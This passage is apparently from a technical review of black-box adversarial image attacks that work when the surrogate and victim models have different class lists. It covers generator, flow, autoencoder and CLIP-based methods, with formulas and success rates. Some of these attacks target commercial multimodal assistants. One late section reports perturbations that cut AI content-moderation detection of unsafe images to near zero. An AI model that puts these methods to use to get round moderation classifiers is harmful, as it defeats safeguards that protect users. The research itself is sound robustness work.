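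With masked PGD, average success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet hardly changed with the number of shared classes, and what change there was went in the expected direction. Success also rose steadily with the share of images in common. A smaller test on ImageNet, with only one run per combination, gave a similar but noisier pattern. Suya and colleagues describe masked PGD as a way to reduce the loss of success from mismatched data, whereas Richards and colleagues mainly claim that the attacker can predict success better, even without knowing how many classes the models share.

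They suggest that an attacker could train two models that share few classes and no training images, use one as the surrogate to attack the other with masked PGD, and treat the success rate as a lower bound on success against the real victim. This bound is only an estimate, because the real victim may differ from these models in architecture and in the kind of images it was trained on.

The estimate also applies only to images from classes that both models have. An attacker whose ImageNet surrogate has no paella class therefore cannot use it to predict whether an attack on a photograph of paella will work.

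## Learned perturbations and image features in place of class scores

An attacker with a photograph of paella can avoid choosing a surrogate class for it by finishing all work with the surrogate before the attack. The attacker uses the surrogate and images with known labels to train a second network, called a generator. During the attack, the generator proposes changes to the photograph, and the attacker uses the victim's scores to decide which changes to pursue. The surrogate's classes influence what the generator learns, but in the purest form of this design, the attacker never has to look up a class during the attack.

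### Searching a smaller space of perturbations

Huang and Zhang introduced an early attack of this kind, TREMBA, in 2020. Its generator has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and a decoder that expands an embedding into a perturbation with the same dimensions as the image. The attacker trains both parts so that the perturbations fool the surrogate. The attacker then varies the embedding at random, decodes each variant, queries the victim with the perturbed image, and moves the embedding towards the variants that worked best.

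The smaller space makes each query more informative. By Cheng and colleagues' formula, 50 random directions capture 4.8% of a gradient's squared length in 1,000 dimensions, compared with about 0.03% in a full image. However, the attacker can use only perturbations that the decoder can produce, so more queries won't help if none of those fools the victim.

An untargeted TREMBA generator needs the surrogate's labels in training but not during the attack. A targeted generator is trained to produce perturbations that make the surrogate output one specific class. It receives an image but no target label, so the attacker has to train another generator for each new target. If the surrogate has no output for "pho", the attacker cannot compute the training loss for a pho generator.

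TREMBA's targeted attacks can also fail when the surrogate and victim have the same classes. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained TREMBA on a ResNet-50 surrogate and attacked four other ImageNet networks in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*. The targeted attacks succeeded on 91.1% of images against VGG-16 but only 13.3% against Inception-v3. Untargeted attacks succeeded on at least 96.9% of images against every victim.

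### A distribution that the victim's scores can adjust

CG-Attack, by Feng and colleagues, replaces the decoder with a conditional flow model. A flow turns random noise into samples of something more complicated through a series of reversible steps. Here the samples are perturbations, and the steps depend on the image x:

z = μ + σ·z₀

η = g(z; x, φ)

Here, z₀ is standard Gaussian noise, μ shifts it, σ scales it, and the flow g, with weights φ, turns the result into a perturbation η. Because every step is reversible, the attacker can also compute how probable any given perturbation is under the flow.

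To train the flow, the attacker scores random perturbations on the surrogate. Let d be the source class's lead over the best competing class, or zero if the attack has succeeded. The flow should give each perturbation within the size limit a probability density proportional to exp(−λd), where λ is a positive constant. With λ = 1, a perturbation that leaves the source class ahead by 3 gets about 5% of the density of a successful one. The attacker does not need a large collection of adversarial images, which would take much longer to create.

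Only φ transfers unchanged. For each new image, the attacker starts with the surrogate's μ and sets σ to one, then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of perturbations from the flow.
2. Query the victim with each of them, and stop if one succeeds.
3. Adjust μ and σ to make perturbations like the best ones more likely.

This partial transfer rests on the assumption that flows trained on two different classifiers would have similar φ and differ mainly in μ and σ. Even if this is wrong, a reversible flow can in principle produce any perturbation in the space it covers, so a poor φ makes good perturbations improbable but does not rule them out, whereas TREMBA's decoder can. However, the published attack searches only low-frequency patterns.

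When the classes matched, the flow's first perturbation often succeeded, and the median untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 needed only one query against each of four victims. Refitting helped less when the surrogate and victim differed more. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, CG-Attack succeeded on 63.3% of images with ordinary surrogates and on 72.1% with an adversarially trained one. SignHunter, which uses no surrogate, succeeded on 60.1%. Compared with SignHunter, CG-Attack with ordinary surrogates raised the success rate by about three percentage points and reduced the average number of queries from 1,585 to 1,374.

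### Whether the distribution depends on class labels

Feng and colleagues describe the distribution of perturbations as "independent with class labels" and expect it to be robust to differences in the class lists. They argue that the flow models the probability of a perturbation given an image, which does not depend on how common each class is. They are right about class frequencies, but the distribution still depends on which classes exist, because d is the gap between two class scores.

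For example, suppose a surrogate has classes for tabby, Persian cat and dog, and a perturbation changes its logits for a tabby photograph to 4, 5 and 1. The surrogate outputs Persian cat, so the attack has succeeded, d is zero and the perturbation gets the full density. Now suppose the victim is the same network with the two cat classes merged. By the earlier formula for superclasses, its cat score is log(e⁴ + e⁵), or about 5.3, which is 4.3 ahead of dog. With λ = 1, the same perturbation of the same photograph gets 1.3% of the full density, solely because the class list changed.

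The design removes the class lookup from untargeted attacks. Once the flow is trained, the attacker uses the source class only to compute the loss from the victim's scores, so a photograph of paella causes no error. The flow may not propose useful perturbations for that photograph, though, because it learned them from images of other things.

Targeted attacks depend more on the surrogate's classes than untargeted attacks do. Feng and colleagues train the targeted flow with a loss that includes the surrogate's score for the target class, so the surrogate must have that class. The attacker could instead start from the untargeted flow and use the victim's scores to refit μ and σ towards the target, but Feng and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks when the training data were mismatched, including when the classes were disjoint.

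### Learning from many attacks and fitting the surrogate to the victim

Yin and colleagues use the same type of flow in MCG, the Meta Conditional Generator, but train it to adapt quickly to each new image. They treat every image as a separate task. In each round of training, the attacker takes 16 images, copies the generator once per image, and gives each copy four training steps on its own image. The attacker then updates the shared weights φ with

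φ ← φ + β · (1/n) Σᵢ (φᵢ − φ)

where φᵢ are the weights of the i-th copy after its four steps, n is the number of images, and β is a small step size. Repeating this moves the shared weights towards a point from which a few steps suffice for most images. All of this takes place on the surrogate, so it costs no victim queries.

MCG's generator produces only a starting perturbation, which the attacker passes to a query method such as Square Attack to continue the attack. Before the attacker passes it on, MCG has two more steps, and both use the surrogate's classes.

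In the first, the attacker trains the surrogate's last three layers to imitate the scores that the victim returned for earlier images and for the current one. The loss for each image is the cross-entropy

−Σₖ fₖ(x) log gₖ(x)

where fₖ is the victim's probability for class k and gₖ is the surrogate's. The sum pairs the two models' outputs by number. If the victim has Food101's 101 classes and the surrogate has ImageNet's 1,000, most of the surrogate's outputs have no partner, and the rest have the wrong one. The attacker could give the surrogate a new final layer with 101 outputs and train it on the victim's scores, but this would amount to building a new food classifier and would probably take many more images.

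In the second step, the attacker adapts the generator to the current image using the margin between the updated surrogate's scores for the source class and the highest-scoring other class. This step works only if the surrogate has an output for the source class. Yin and colleagues could use it on the Imagga tagging service because, as they note, their test photographs came from ImageNet.

Yin and colleagues report that MCG usually improved other attacks even when the surrogate and victim had no classes in common, but they do not explain how they ran the fitting step in those tests. In one test, the surrogate had CIFAR-10's 10 outputs and the victim had CIFAR-100's 100. In another, the two models had five ImageNet classes each, so the cross-entropy could be computed but would pair unrelated classes.

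Their results with matching classes suggest that an attacker could skip both steps without losing much. The table shows how often the generator's first perturbation fooled the victim when the surrogate was ResNet-50.

| Version of the generator | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to imitate white-box perturbations | 35.2% | 46.1% |
| Trained across many images as well | 56.8% | 70.0% |
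| Also adapted to each image on the original surrogate | 57.9% | 70.4% |
| Also adapted on a surrogate fitted to the victim | 60.1% | 71.3% |

Training across many images adds more than 20 percentage points. The two steps that look up classes during the attack add 3.3 points on one victim and 1.3 on the other. However, the generator was trained and tested on the same ten ImageNet classes, so the table doesn't show how well it would work on other classes. Its training also used surrogate labels, both in the white-box attacks it imitated and in the loss for each task.

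### Separating visual and adversarial features

DifAttack, by Liu and colleagues, and its successor DifAttack++ use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into features and reconstructs the image from them. Both attacks divide these features into visual features, which should determine what the image looks like, and adversarial features, which should determine whether it fools a classifier. The attacker can then change the adversarial features while keeping the visual features fixed.

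To train the autoencoder, the attacker takes a clean image, runs an untargeted white-box attack on a randomly chosen surrogate, and keeps both versions. The autoencoder extracts the two groups of features from each version, exchanges them, and reconstructs two mixed images. The training loss penalises any departure from the following results:

| Visual features from | Adversarial features from | Mixed image should look like | Surrogates should output |
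|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial image | Clean image | Adversarial image | The correct class |
| Clean image | Adversarial image | Clean image | Any wrong class |

The second mixed image has to fool all the surrogates, even though the original attack targeted only one. This encourages adversarial features that work on several networks. Another loss term requires the autoencoder to reconstruct each original image when nothing is exchanged.

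DifAttack uses a single autoencoder with one layer that separates the features. DifAttack++ has two such layers and two autoencoders, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. According to Liu and colleagues, it uses separate autoencoders because adversarial images have different statistics from clean ones. In one comparison, training both autoencoders took about four hours, whereas training DifAttack's single autoencoder took about a day.

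The search resembles NES, but every candidate passes through the autoencoder before it reaches the victim:

1. Add random noise to the starting image to create a batch of variants.
2. Extract the adversarial features of each variant and combine them with the visual features of the starting image.
3. Reconstruct an image from each combination and clip it to the perturbation limit.
4. Query the victim with the batch, and stop if an image succeeds.
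5. Shift the average of the noise towards the variants with the better scores, and repeat.

The autoencoder helps by turning arbitrary noise into changes similar to those that fooled the surrogates. It does not reduce the number of dimensions the attacker searches, because the noise has as many values as the image. In targeted attacks on four older ImageNet networks with matching classes, DifAttack succeeded on 98.8% of images with an average of 2,535 queries, while NES succeeded on 46.4% with an average of 8,325. NES results depend heavily on its settings, but this difference is too large to dismiss.

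The surrogates' labels influence the adversarial features during training, and after that only the victim's classes matter. This is also true of targeted attacks, because the attacker trains the autoencoder on untargeted examples and introduces the target only later, in the loss computed from the victim's scores. The attacker can therefore use one autoencoder for any target class, including one that no surrogate has. TREMBA and the targeted version of CG-Attack lack this advantage.

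### Starting from the clean image

When the classes match, DifAttack++ uses the surrogates during the attack, first running a strong transfer attack on them and then starting the search from its result. The surrogates need an output for the target class in a targeted attack, and for the source class in an untargeted one.

In the open-set version, the attacker instead starts from the clean image and takes the visual features from the autoencoder for clean images. The adversarial features still come from the other autoencoder. Liu and colleagues made this change because they expect examples made on surrogates with different classes to transfer poorly.

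The DifAttack++ paper adds the method's parts one at a time in its tests with matching classes, which gives an idea of how much performance is lost without a given part. The table shows averages over the same four networks. All the untargeted attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Targeted success | Targeted queries | Untargeted queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DifAttack | 98.8% | 2,535 | 134 |
| With two autoencoders | 99.3% | 2,367 | 111 |
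| With a second separating layer as well | 99.4% | 2,150 | 92 |
| With a transferred start as well (DifAttack++) | 99.6% | 1,211 | 58 |
| MCG with Square Attack | 98.6% | 1,933 | 80 |

Starting from the clean image raises the average number of queries by 78% in targeted attacks and 59% in untargeted ones, with almost no effect on success. DifAttack++ needs fewer queries than MCG with Square Attack only when it has the transferred start, which a missing class removes. MCG also had matching classes in this test, so the table doesn't show which method would lose more without them.

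In untargeted attacks, an attacker might still get some use from the transferred start. If the surrogate labels a photograph of pho "soup bowl", the attacker could push the image away from "soup bowl", query the victim once, and keep the result if the victim's margin loss has risen. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether reconstruction features generalise better

Liu and colleagues attribute DifAttack++'s open-set performance to its feature space. They argue that its features depend less on the training dataset than the spaces of TREMBA and CG-Attack do, because its features must also reconstruct images, whereas those spaces produce only perturbations. An autoencoder trained on varied photographs can plausibly reconstruct a bowl of pho it has never seen, but a perturbation generator has learned only what fools a particular set of classifiers.

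The argument supports the visual features better than the adversarial ones. Good reconstruction means that the altered image still looks like pho, but it does not show that changing the adversarial features will affect the victim's scores. As in TREMBA and CG-Attack, those features are learned with a loss that uses the surrogates' labels.

The experiments do not settle the question either. Liu and colleagues say that CG-Attack can run in an open-set attack, but their comparison on Food101 and ObjectNet leaves out CG-Attack and TREMBA. It compares their method only with DifAttack and four attacks that mainly search with queries. The result shows that the autoencoder helps, but not that reconstruction is the reason. The tests that add one part at a time use matching classes, and none removes the reconstruction loss.

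Training two more autoencoders would help test Liu and colleagues' explanation. If it is right, an autoencoder trained without the reconstruction loss should lose more of its advantage on Food101 than on ImageNet. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct, without surrogates, would show how much of the benefit comes from restricting the search to image-like changes. SimBA already benefits from restricting its search to low-frequency patterns, which requires no surrogate.

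Liu and colleagues also state that the features are not closely related to specific categories. When they swapped the adversarial features within each of three pairs of clean photographs, the changes were concentrated on the main object, such as a black stork or a dining table, much like the regions a classifier relies on. This suggests that the adversarial features depend on the parts of the image that classifiers use as evidence of a class. That may help the attack when the victim relies on the same object, but it is weak support for the claim that the features have little to do with classes.

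### An example image instead of a target label

All these attacks need the victim's scores to find a target the surrogate lacks. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) proposes CD-MTA (Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack), a targeted attack that needs no queries. The attacker specifies the target by supplying a picture of it. To make a victim label a photograph of paella as pho, the attacker gives the attack's generator the paella photograph and any photograph of pho.

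The generator encodes both images and inserts the features of the target image into those of the source image, position by position. It then decodes the result into a perturbation with an l-infinity limit of 16/255. Its training loss is

10 · [1 − cos(f(x′), f(xₜ))] + [1 − cos(E(x′), E(xₜ))]

where x′ is the altered image, xₜ is the example of the target, f gives the features at an intermediate layer of the surrogate, and E gives the features from the generator's own encoder. Both terms become smaller as the altered image's features come to resemble the example's. Neither contains a class score or a label.

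The first term accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. Without it, success on new ImageNet classes stayed below 1%. The second term usually added at most a few percentage points, though in one test on car models it raised success from 6.1% to 15.6%. The best surrogate layers describe the image on a 14 by 14 grid. Later layers and the class scores worked less well because, according to Gonçalves and colleagues, they are too specific to the surrogate's dataset and classes.

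Like the proxy attack of Inkawhich and colleagues, CD-MTA matches intermediate features, but the attacker needs neither a related class in the surrogate nor queries to build a correspondence matrix.

### Target data in earlier cross-domain attacks

Researchers claimed that several earlier targeted attacks work on a victim trained on a different dataset. Gonçalves and colleagues found that five of these attacks used the victim's dataset in training. The generator received only images from another source, but the attacker computed its loss with a white-box classifier trained on the victim's dataset. One of the attacks also used that dataset's labels, and two used its images to learn what each target class looks like. An attacker with this access could train a surrogate with the victim's classes, so these results don't show whether an attack works when the surrogate lacks those classes.

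To compare attacks without this leak, Gonçalves and colleagues trained generators on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on the other 800. CGNC, one of the five, describes the target to its generator with text features from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. It succeeded on no more than 3.7% of images from the new classes, even when the victim was the surrogate. GAKer, which like CD-MTA uses an example image, did better. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, GAKer had a success rate of 23.1% on ResNet-152 and 1.4% on ViT, compared with 56.9% and 8.9% for CD-MTA.

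If failed attacks were spread evenly across classes, about 20% would fall in the 200 training classes. The measured share was 26% to 40% for CGNC and GAKer, so these generators often pushed images towards classes they were trained on. For CD-MTA it was 16% to 19%, about the same as for random noise.

Gonçalves and colleagues object that GAKer processes the example image with a classifier trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the 800 that are supposed to be new. But this ImageNet test has a similar leak, because CD-MTA's training loss takes its features from the same kind of classifier. Although CD-MTA's generator never saw images of the 800 classes, it learned to imitate features from a network trained to distinguish them.

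The tests on other datasets are cleaner because the generator and the surrogate were trained only on ImageNet. The table gives targeted success rates averaged over all target classes. The ranges for CD-MTA cover three surrogates and, for the first three datasets, three victims. The last column gives the average success rate against a victim that returns the same label for every image.

| Victim's dataset | CD-MTA | Best result of CGNC or GAKer | One label for every image |
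|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (bird species) | 5.9–12.8% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 5.3–21.1% | 1.8% | 1% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 4.8–18.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.9–4.3% | 1.0% | 1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15.7–19.3% | 9.9% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0–13.1% | 9.9% | 10% |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 5.8–6.7% | 10.4% | 10% |

The results for birds, aircraft and cars are good evidence that an example image can replace a missing target class. The victims had about 100 to 200 closely related classes, and CD-MTA hit the intended class at least five times as often as a constant answer would. Training the generator on three surrogates at once raised the average hit rate over these datasets to 19.1%, from 14.7% with the best single surrogate.

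On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the figures do not show that the example image had any effect. CD-MTA's success rates are close to or below 10%, and CGNC's are what would be expected if the victim's output were unrelated to the requested target. Even a rate below 10% could reflect some control over the output, because a victim that was unaffected by the perturbation and classified every image correctly would never output the target. Success rates for unaltered images and random noise would help distinguish some control from none, but Gonçalves and colleagues do not report them for these datasets.

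Even the better rates are low for an attacker who has only one image to alter. Inkawhich and colleagues averaged 21% to 44% with proxy features, but only on selected targets, while CD-MTA's figures include every target. CD-MTA might be useful as the first step of a query attack, as Inkawhich's proxy attack was, but Gonçalves and colleagues did not test that.

Class information still enters CD-MTA through the choice of images. The attacker uses ImageNet labels to select training pictures and to make sure that each source and target belong to different classes. During the attack, the attacker also needs a picture that the victim model would classify as the target class. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since someone who wants to impersonate a particular person to a face-recognition system knows who that person is and can find a photograph. Their experiments took these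 pictures from the test set of the victim's dataset, so they probably resembled the victim's training images more closely than pictures found elsewhere would.

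## Victims with no fixed list of classes

With CD-MTA, an attacker can specify a missing class by supplying a picture. Some surrogates also accept a written name, because they have no fixed classes. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

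### Scoring an image against a written label

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn images and text into embeddings of the same length. Each training step uses 32,768 images and their texts, raising the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowering it between mismatched pairs.

To classify a photograph, the user writes a list of labels and puts each one into a sentence such as "A photo of a pizza". The score of label k is

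zₖ = a · cos(E_I(x), E_T(tₖ))

where E_I(x) is the embedding of the image, E_T(tₖ) is the embedding of the sentence for label k, and a is a constant learned in training, at most 100. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a photograph of paella has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "paella", 0.27 with "pho" and 0.22 with "chocolate cake". With a = 100, the logits are 30, 27 and 22, and paella gets a probability of 0.95. If the user deletes "paella" from the list, the same photograph is classified as pho with a probability of 0.99. The class space is the list the user supplies, so the answer always comes from it.

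CLIP reaches over 90% accuracy on Food101 without training on it, so it is a natural surrogate for a food classifier. Liu and colleagues instead used CLIP models as victims in their tests on Food101 and ObjectNet. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak on satellite images, German traffic signs and tumours in lymph nodes. An attacker can give CLIP the class names of a medical classifier, but the resulting scores may have little to do with what is in the image.

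### Giving the surrogate the victim's class names

An attacker who knows Food101's 101 class names can enter them all. The surrogate then covers all 10,100 pairs of source and target classes, compared with 12 pairs for an ImageNet surrogate matched by exact name. To turn the paella photograph into pho, the attacker starts from a margin of 27 − 30 = −3 and follows its gradient. The surrogate also has a score for lobster roll if that class becomes the runner-up during an untargeted attack.

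The victim may still respond to different features. In a simplified linear example, let x₁ be a change in texture and x₂ a change in colour, and let the two margins for "pho" over "paella" be

victim: −1 + x₁

CLIP: −1 + 0.28x₁ + 0.96x₂

CLIP's gradient and the victim's gradient both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.28. A step of length 1 along CLIP's gradient brings CLIP to the boundary between the classes but raises the victim's margin only to −0.72. The attacker would need a step about 3.6 times as long in the same direction to reach the victim's boundary.

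Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this with real networks in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*. They ran targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, using first a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then CLIP as the surrogate. The target class was "hen", and the l-infinity limit was 32/255, which is twice the usual limit. Of the attacks they used, Logit Margin and FFT are transfer attacks that optimise each image separately, while CGNC trains a generator.

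| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate, all victims | CLIP surrogate, all victims | ResNet-50 surrogate, ViT victims | CLIP surrogate, ViT victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 40.6% | 9.4% | 24.5% | 23.5% |
| FFT | 65.3% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 23.6% |
| CGNC | 66.9% | 28.2% | 27.5% | 60.7% |

Both surrogates can score every ImageNet class, so missing outputs cannot explain the lower averages. Architecture probably explains part of the difference. The CLIP surrogate used a ViT image encoder, and against ViT victims it did about as well as ResNet-50 in two attacks and much better in the third.

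Xu and colleagues then designed an attack for CLIP, called UnivIntruder, which reached an average of 69.7% on the same victims. It learns a single perturbation δ for all images, using public photographs from classes that the victim lacks. For each photograph, the attacker computes

cos(E_I(x + δ) − E_I(x), E_T(target) − E_T(source))

The first difference is the change in the image's embedding, and the second is the change in meaning from the photograph's own label to the target. The attacker computes the same similarity for each of the victim's other class names and adjusts δ to raise the target's similarity relative to the others. The source label does not have to be on the victim's list.

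During training, the attacker also rotates, shifts and partly covers the images at random. Without these changes, success on ResNet victims fell from 77.6% to 2.4%. The changes add no information about the victim's classes, so the high success rate depends on more than having the right class names. They probably help by preventing δ from relying on details that only this surrogate responds to.

The victim's outputs can correct some of the remaining disagreement. When Xu and colleagues started a label-only attack on ResNet-50 from the perturbation, with a limit of 16/255, the average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350.

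### When the names are incomplete or unknown

UnivIntruder assumes that the attacker knows all the victim's class names, but the names need not be exact. Replacing them with paraphrases, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", lowered the attack's success rate by less than five percentage points. Adding 1,000 irrelevant names made little difference.

Knowing only the target's name hurt the attack more. On four types of ImageNet victim, the success rate fell from 63–85% to 14–25%. The other class names matter because ImageNet has many classes close to "hen", such as "partridge", and the attacker needs their names to steer the image away from them.

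A name can also be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues give the example of "boxer", which is a breed of dog in one dataset but could mean an athlete. Adding "a type of pet" to the sentence resolves this. "A type of food" could do the same for "drumstick", if the attacker knows the victim classifies food.

If the attacker knows the target only as "class 37", they have no text to encode and so cannot compute a target score or margin. Radford and colleagues had the same problem with a flower dataset and a traffic-sign dataset, whose published versions apparently gave only class numbers. The attacker can still use ODS with any list of words, because it doesn't need the correct class names. A longer list helps only up to a point, since all the scores depend on the same embedding and the coimage cannot have more dimensions than the embedding.

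If the attacker doesn't know a class's name, photographs that the victim assigns to that class can replace it. Xu and colleagues tested image embeddings in place of text on a classifier of 83 celebrities' faces. One photograph per person worked better than the person's name, and four raised the success rate above 90%. On ImageNet and CIFAR, names worked about as well as 16 photographs per class, or better. The photographs came from the victim's training dataset, so pictures from elsewhere might work less well.

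### Models that answer in sentences

A multimodal model such as GPT-4o takes an image and a question and replies in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. It might describe the same photograph as "a monkey" or "a small animal behind a wire fence". Someone with access to the model's internal probabilities can still use it as a classifier. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) does this with captioning models by scoring each class name as a possible caption. An attacker who sees only the reply does not have these scores, so they cannot compute a margin loss.

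Success is also harder to define. Xu and colleagues added their "hen" perturbation, limited to 16/255, to photographs and asked three commercial models to classify the altered images.

| Reply | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| Both the original object and the target | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, with the target described as an unnatural overlay | 0% | 10% | 24% |
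| Only the original object | 16% | 20% | 18% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |

They counted the first two rows as successes, which gives rates of 80%, 64% and 54%. If only the first row counted, the rate for GPT-4o would be 16%.

Many recent attacks specify the target with an image instead of a class. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which uses three CLIP models as surrogates. At each step, the attacker crops the altered image at random, enlarges the crop to full size, and increases the cosine similarity between the crop's embedding and the target image's embedding, averaged over the surrogates. This calculation uses no class names or scores. Without cropping, the altered image came closer to the target in the surrogates' embeddings but fooled the victims less often.

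To measure success, Li and colleagues had the victim describe both the altered image and the target image. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. They also labelled each target image with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many keywords matched the victim's description of the altered image. The table gives results for 100 images with a limit of 16/255.

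| Criterion | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| At least one keyword | 82% | 75% | 31% |
| More than half the keywords | 54% | 53% | 18% |
| All keywords | 13% | 11% | 3% |

The same altered images give a success rate of 95% or 13% on GPT-4o, depending on how much of the target the description must contain.

### A stricter threshold on newer models

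Later work kept this basic design. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also uses three CLIP surrogates and pairs 1,000 source photographs with random targets from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) aligns both the whole images and small patches of them.

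In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same three surrogates as M-Attack but matched features from several late layers instead of only the last. Their O-Attack also moves the image towards captions of the target and away from captions of the source. They raised the similarity threshold to 0.5. On their scale, scores between 0.3 and 0.5 mean that two descriptions share only a general theme, while those from 0.5 to 0.7 require the same subject.

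With a perturbation limit of 16/255, O-Attack succeeded on an average of 77.1% of images across ten commercial models, from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3. M-Attack averaged 36.2%. Its success rate on GPT-5.4 was 29.1%, far below the 95% that Li and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, but both the victim and the threshold had changed, so the difference is not evidence that newer models are harder to fool.

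Descriptions rarely match by chance at this threshold, since the weakest attack in the comparison averaged 0.6%. O-Attack therefore clearly has some control over what the victims describe, but that control is often partial. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, several models described sheep inside a red truck or trailer, a mixed result that a classifier's top label could not show.

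If sᵢ is the similarity score for image i, the success rate at threshold τ is the share of images with sᵢ > τ. This rate can't rise as τ rises, because every image that passes a strict threshold also passes a looser one. Nie and colleagues compared O-Attack with FOA-Attack, an earlier feature-alignment method, on 19 models with τ from 0.1 to 0.9. Both success rates fell as τ rose, and on many models they approached zero at the strictest thresholds. O-Attack stayed ahead over most of the range, so its advantage depends less on the threshold than the 77.1% figure does.

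### Class mismatch or a different task

These attacks succeed even though the surrogates and victims share no list of outputs, which supports the view that image features can transfer when class scores cannot. But they are weak evidence about a surrogate that has never learned the victim's classes, such as an ImageNet surrogate used against a victim that recognizes paella. CLIP's training images almost certainly include sheep, boats and most other things in everyday photographs, because Radford and colleagues collected them by searching for 500,000 terms, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

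Some victims may also resemble the surrogates internally. Of the 24 models that Nie and colleagues tested, attacks succeeded most often on LLaVA v1.6 (95.5%), whose image encoder is itself a CLIP model. The attackers do not know which encoders the commercial models use, so they cannot tell how much of the success on those models comes from similar encoders.

Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on content moderation, which is closer to ordinary classification because the models have only two possible answers. They asked two models whether images contained a specified kind of unsafe content. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The surrogates had no "safe" or "unsafe" output, but almost any harmless description was enough for the attack to succeed, so the test is more like an untargeted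 attack than a targeted one.

The ImageNet experiments of Xu and colleagues are more directly relevant, because the victims have fixed classes and an attack's success depends on the victim's top label. But the attacker supplies those classes to CLIP, so the experiments test a way of removing the mismatch. To measure the effect of missing classes, researchers could train two CLIP-type surrogates, one with food images and captions and one without, and use both to attack the same Food101 victim. The surrogate trained without food would still accept "paella" as a class name, but it would not have learned what paella looks like.

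## What experiments with different classes have measured

Comparing two such surrogates on one victim would show directly how much the missing classes matter. Most published tests instead start from a closed-set test and then train or choose a new victim with other classes. The new victim may be easier or harder to fool for reasons unrelated to the surrogate.

| Attack | Surrogate's classes | Victim's classes | Other changes from the closed-set test |
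|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | Five of CIFAR-10's | The other five | Each model learns from half the images |
| MCG | Five of ImageNet's | Five others | Surrogate and victim are new, small-scale models |
| MCG | CIFAR-10's | CIFAR-100's | New victims and photographs |
| DifAttack++ | ImageNet's | Food101's or ObjectNet's | CLIP victims and new photographs |
| Dispersed Sampling Attack | ImageNet's or CIFAR-10's | The same | Each model learns from half the images |

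Surrogate-free attacks can serve as a control. Changing the surrogate cannot affect them, so if their results change, the victim or the test images must have become easier or harder to attack.

### CIFAR-10 in two groups of five classes

Feng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on four types of network trained on CIFAR-10, each time using the other three types as surrogates. They allowed an l-infinity perturbation of about 8/255 and 10,000 queries per image. They compared a closed-set test with Case 1, where only the training images differ, and Case 2, where surrogates and victims have five classes each and share none.

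The success rate of SimBA, which uses no surrogate, rose from 68.3% in the closed-set test to 88.4% in Case 2 on VGG, and from 74.0% to 91.2% on DenseNet. The victims in Case 2 were therefore easier for SimBA to attack. One likely reason is that they were trained on half as many images.

P-RGF, which uses surrogates, performed worse, with its success rate on DenseNet falling from 99.6% to 93.6%. A control is needed to tell whether the missing classes caused this six-point drop. The table gives success rates on DenseNet for P-RGF and five surrogate-free attacks. Bandits is a version of NES that reuses information from earlier steps, and NATTACK is a relative of NES that learns a distribution of successful perturbations.

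| Attack on DenseNet | Same classes and images | Same classes, different images (Case 1) | Different classes (Case 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 99.6% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| SimBA | 74.0% | 84.5% | 91.2% |
| NES | 94.3% | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| Bandits | 96.0% | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| NATTACK | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| SignHunter | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.1% |

From the first column to the last, P-RGF lost 6.0 points while SimBA gained 17.2, so P-RGF fell by 23.2 points relative to SimBA. Bandits lost 2.4 points, so P-RGF fell by 3.6 relative to it. P-RGF fell relative to every control, so its surrogates had probably become less useful, but the estimated size of the loss depends almost entirely on the choice of control. SimBA is a poor control for estimating this loss because it started at 74.0% and had room to improve, while P-RGF could have gained at most 0.4 points.

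The middle column shows that the missing classes may not be the cause. P-RGF's rate had already fallen to 93.7% when the surrogates had all the victim's classes and only the training images differed. Removing the classes as well lowered it by another 0.1 points. With samples of this size, chance can easily produce a difference of two points.

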